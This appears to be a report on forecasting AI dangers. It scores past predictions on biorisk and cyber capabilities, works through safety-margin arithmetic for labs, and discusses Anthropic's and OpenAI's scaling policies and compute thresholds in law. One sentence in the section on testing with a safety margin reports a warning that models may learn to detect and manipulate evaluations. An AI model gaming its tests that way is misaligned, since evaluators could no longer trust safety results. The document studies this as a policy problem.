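The AI Digest survey for 2025 asked directly about danger. At the time, OpenAI rated its models' risk in four areas as low, medium, high or critical, and respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise by the end of the year. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that these "pre-mitigation" ratings described a model without its safeguards. We can calculate Brier scores from the results that Epoch AI reports.

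| Rating | Median probability of a rise | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Rose | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Rose | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Rose | 0.12 |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The average score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to show much, but the respondents' one clear miss was on the rating that mattered most, since OpenAI's system required safeguards before release for models rated high but not for those rated medium. Nine forecasters on Metaculus gave a similar answer, 40%, to *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024).

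The respondents' forecast of 30% gave less than even odds to what happened, but it was still high enough to justify preparing. If being unprepared is nine times as bad as preparing too early, a lab should have its safeguards ready once the probability reaches 10%.

Experts made a much larger forecasting error about virology. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well people or models can troubleshoot complex laboratory procedures. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

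The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most predicted that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on a virology test until after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, researchers had found that o3 could already do so, which made the typical forecast more than five years too late.

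The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Anyone who trusted the experts' dates for when AI would do so would have planned for the lower risk, when the experts' own reasoning implied the higher one. The survey was still useful. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that the researchers tested existing models for this capability because the experts had linked it to so much extra risk.

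The experts put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Taken literally, the difference is at least 850 expected deaths a year. These are rough judgements about an event with little precedent, but they suggest that introducing safeguards too late would do far more harm than introducing them too early.

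Forecasters made the opposite error about how much AI would help people in a real laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare forecasts with the results of a randomised trial run by the non-profit Active Site. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use mid-2025 language models, some with their biological safeguards removed.

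| Novices who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups were about equal in size, roughly five people succeeded without AI and four with it. The trial was therefore too small to rule out a modest benefit, but at a success rate of 27%, about 20 people would have succeeded. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of AI users to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Models have improved a lot since mid-2025, so the original trial is weak evidence about what current models can do.

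The forecasters predicted much slower progress than occurred on a written test, and much faster progress than occurred in practical help. The trial found no measurable benefit from such help in mid-2025, the year OpenAI raised its rating to high, which makes the AI Digest respondents' doubts seem more reasonable. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5.2, which came out after the trial, probably met OpenAI's definition.

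Written tests alone cannot settle the disagreement. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that even benchmarks of practical laboratory skills miss many real-world complications. Existing tests also don't measure the physical obstacles that make sceptics doubt the danger, and companies often disclose too little for outsiders to judge how good their other tests are.

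### When the danger level is uncertain

Imagine that the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours and a lab expects models to become dangerous at 128 hours. That is three doublings away. If each doubling takes four months, the danger will arrive in

3 × 4 = 12 months

The lab may be wrong about the danger level. If its estimate could be off by two doublings in either direction, the true level could be from 32 hours (four working days) to 512 hours (about three working months). The lab may also be wrong about the pace, since doublings might take seven months.

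| What is uncertain | When the danger arrives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months |
| The pace only | 12 to 21 months |
| The danger level only | 4 to 20 months |
| Both | 4 to 35 months |

Perfect knowledge of the trend would narrow the range from 4–35 months to 4–20, but it would not change the earliest date, which matters most to a cautious lab. Learning the danger level to within one doubling would narrow the range to 8–28 months, even with the pace still uncertain. The lab could then be confident for four more months that the danger had not arrived. In this example, research on what makes a model dangerous, such as larger versions of Active Site's trial, is more useful than a better forecast of the trend.

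Suppose the lab needs a safeguard that takes seven and a half months to build, as Anthropic's system for finding jailbreaks did. If the lab starts today and the danger arrives after four months, the safeguard will be three and a half months late. If the danger arrives after 20 months, the safeguard will sit idle for about a year. If the lab delays the work to finish at month 12, the safeguard could be eight months late.

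Weighing the harm of being late against the harm of being early gives a more precise answer. If every date between 4 and 20 months from now is equally likely, and being late is nine times as harmful as being early, the lab should be ready in 5.6 months, so it should have started about two months ago.

### Planning by aggregate trends

The best argument for relying on aggregate trends is that a lab does not have to guess which danger will come first. A broad measure covers abilities that nobody thought to ask about, and averaging removes most of the surprises that affect only one test. Aggregate trends are also the natural measure for the danger that AI could speed up AI research so much that all the other dangers arrive sooner.

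Anthropic plans safety work around a trend in AI capabilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out two ways to reach the company's threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", in which Anthropic sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. A page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December still listed this version as current.

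Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one, not making each researcher twice as productive. If compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. Anthropic also compares the current pace with the fastest it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI was contributing much. The requirement about automation matters because progress on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled in 2024, mainly due to the arrival of reasoning models rather than automation.

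In 2026, well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. In August the company estimated its acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. In November, Cotra (2026) took METR's evidence to show that Anthropic had crossed it by then, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

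The measurements were too imprecise to settle the matter. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other labs. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

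A change of pace also takes time to show up in a trend. Epoch AI's index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so doubled progress would add an extra point or so each month. The top of Epoch AI's 90% range for November 2026 was six points above its central projection. A lab relying on the index would therefore need about five months of doubled progress before a typical new record fell outside the range. In the worked example, the earliest possible danger comes after only four months.

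Anthropic's rule avoids this delay by allowing it to act on expected progress. On 10 November 2026, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. Zinner notes that the company did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

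### Forecasting particular dangers

A lab choosing safeguards needs to know whether to prepare for biological weapons, cyberattacks or something else, and a general trend in a capability index gives little help with that choice. Specific forecasts can also take little effort to produce, and they can account for the effect of safeguards, as the biosecurity experts' forecasts did. *AI and Biological Risk* goes further by dividing the danger into stages and giving a median date for each. According to the paper, AI can already support experts in acquiring and deploying biological weapons.

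Past results give little reason to trust forecast dates. Biosecurity experts predicted a date more than five years too late for the virology test, and the AI Digest respondents underestimated the score on Cybench, the hacking benchmark, by 20 points. A lab can allow for this by giving more weight to early dates, but it has no reliable way to know how much more. The laboratory trial is also a reason not to assume that everything will happen sooner than forecast.

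Forecasts of danger are also hard to score. Sempere observes that if a forecast of high risk persuades people to take precautions, the harm may never happen and the forecast will look wrong. Forecasters could estimate what the risk would be without precautions, but once people have taken them, nobody can check the estimate. Questions about the worst outcomes may not resolve until it is too late to use the answer.

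The biosecurity survey avoided part of this problem by asking about a test result that researchers could check immediately. A lab could do the same for each safeguard it is considering. It would choose a measurable warning sign and ask forecasters how likely a model is to show that sign within the time needed to build the safeguard. It would start work when the probability passed a limit it had chosen. The forecast would then only need to put the probability on the correct side of that limit.

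Research planned several years ahead needs forecasts that reach equally far, and those have a poor record. Compute projections made in 2022 were off by 10 to 26 months after three and a half years, and researchers' median date for AI solving a Millennium problem was 28 years too late. A funder could reasonably favour research that would be useful whether dangerous systems arrive in two years or ten, and start with the projects that take longest. Sempere suggests asking forecasters more practical questions, such as whether a particular safety research programme will succeed. He thinks most AI forecasts have had limited value because nobody had a specific decision in mind when asking for them.

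### Testing with a safety margin

Some labs try to depend less on forecasts by testing models often and acting while the models are still some distance from a dangerous level of capability. This is appealing because so many forecast dates have been wrong, and a test can reveal an ability that nobody expected. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model without stronger safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold.

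OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also bases safeguards on capabilities. It requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with a "High" capability before releasing it. A "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach and published a separate document explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union.

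Testing still requires a forecast of how fast models will improve in the near future. The margin, measured in doublings, has to cover the time until the next test and the time needed to build safeguards:

margin = (months between tests + months to build safeguards) / months per doubling

Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. The table uses those intervals, a doubling time of four months, and a safeguard that takes seven and a half months.

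| Time between tests | Safeguards | Margin needed | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Not yet built | 2.6 doublings | 6 |
| 6 months | Not yet built | 3.4 doublings | 10 |
| 3 months | Ready | 0.75 doublings | 1.7 |

A lab whose danger level might be only one doubling away has room for a margin of 0.75 doublings but not 2.6, and the smaller margin is enough only if the lab has already built its safeguards. Building safeguards early therefore helps much more than testing twice as often. If doublings suddenly took two months instead of four, every margin in the table would have to double, so a lab should also allow for a change of pace.

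Labs may release several models within one reporting period. For example, METR published its evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 ten weeks apart. Anthropic therefore also has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, Anthropic has 30 days after recognising this to publish the analysis.

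Outside testers often have little time and limited access. METR (2026) had ten business days to run its own tests on Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR (2026) also published observations of Mythos 5.2 that it had made by 23 September, before the model came out on 9 November. Tests before release give a lab time to respond, but its staff may already be using the model.

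The hardest problem is deciding what result should count as dangerous. The virology test and the laboratory trial supported opposite conclusions in the same year, and a wide safety margin offers little protection if it is based on the wrong test. Anthropic also warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. It says in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it calls instead for developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe. Such an argument is more flexible than a fixed score, but people can disagree about whether it is strong enough.

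### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which developers must follow special rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers models trained with more than 10^26. Compute has a large practical advantage because a developer can calculate it before training starts. Under the EU law, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold.

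Compute is a poor measure of danger, though, and it gets worse with time. If better algorithms keep making training three times more efficient each year, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with a ninth of the compute, and the new model would fall below California's threshold. If the past trend in training compute also continued, the largest training run would grow 25-fold over the same two years. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more models while still missing some that are as capable as the models it was meant to cover.

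Sempere points out that people may count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation or two. This twofold difference equals about five months of growth in the compute used in the largest training run, which is as large as many of the forecasting errors.

He also suggests a definition that changes as the field does. A "leading lab" would be one that, in the past two years, had carried out a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest at the time. Lawmakers could use this rule without forecasting compute growth, but someone would need good data on the largest run, which developers increasingly keep secret. The rule would also exempt a model as its rivals grew, even if it remained just as dangerous.

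Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must also define tiers of risk and estimate when their models will reach tiers they have not reached yet. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. Regulators could compare those estimates with what happens to build a record of how well companies forecast the dangers themselves, rather than the benchmarks used as proxies for them.
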